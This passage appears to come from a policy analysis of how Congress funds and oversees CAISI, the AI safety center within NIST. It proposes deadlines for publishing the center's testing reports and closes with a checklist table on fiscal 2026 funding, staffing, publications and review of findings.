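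Appropriators could respond by requiring CAISI to publish its testing reports within a set number of days of a model's release, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. They could also withhold part of a larger account until the reports appear, which would put pressure on the department without cutting the center's funding. NIST has proposed judging CAISI's funding increase by the number of testing reports the center publishes on frontier models, so it would be hard to object to a request for those reports.

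The rules on moving money require notice when an agency relocates employees or reorganizes an office. An informal change in who supervises the staff may avoid that requirement, because no budget document would record it. An authorization law could address this by stating who supervises the director and who may review findings before publication.

### A checklist for a safety appropriation

Anyone with the act and its explanatory statement can answer the questions about wording in an afternoon, but the questions about staff and publications need to be checked again every few months, because staffing and output can change while the budget stays the same.

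| Question | Where to look | CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a signed law provided the money? | The appropriations act | Yes, within NIST's research account |
| Does the act name the program or its task? | The act's text | No |
| Is the sum a minimum? | "Not less than" or "up to" | No, it is a maximum |
| Does the wording require safety work? | Report language | Only in part: "research, standards, and testing" |
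| Is the money new? | Other programs in the same account | Uncertain; the ceiling is the same as in 2024 |
| Has the agency committed the money? | The spending plan, then contracts and payroll | NIST planned $11 million, but its spending plan was late |
| Has the program filled its posts? | Staff lists and vacancies | No permanent director since July |
| Can outsiders read the results? | The program's publications | Some, but very little on American models |
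| Who can change or block a finding? | Reporting lines and review rules | Unclear since the reports of White House supervision |
| What happens if the next bill is late? | The stopgap law and its exceptions | Funding continues at about the 2026 rate |
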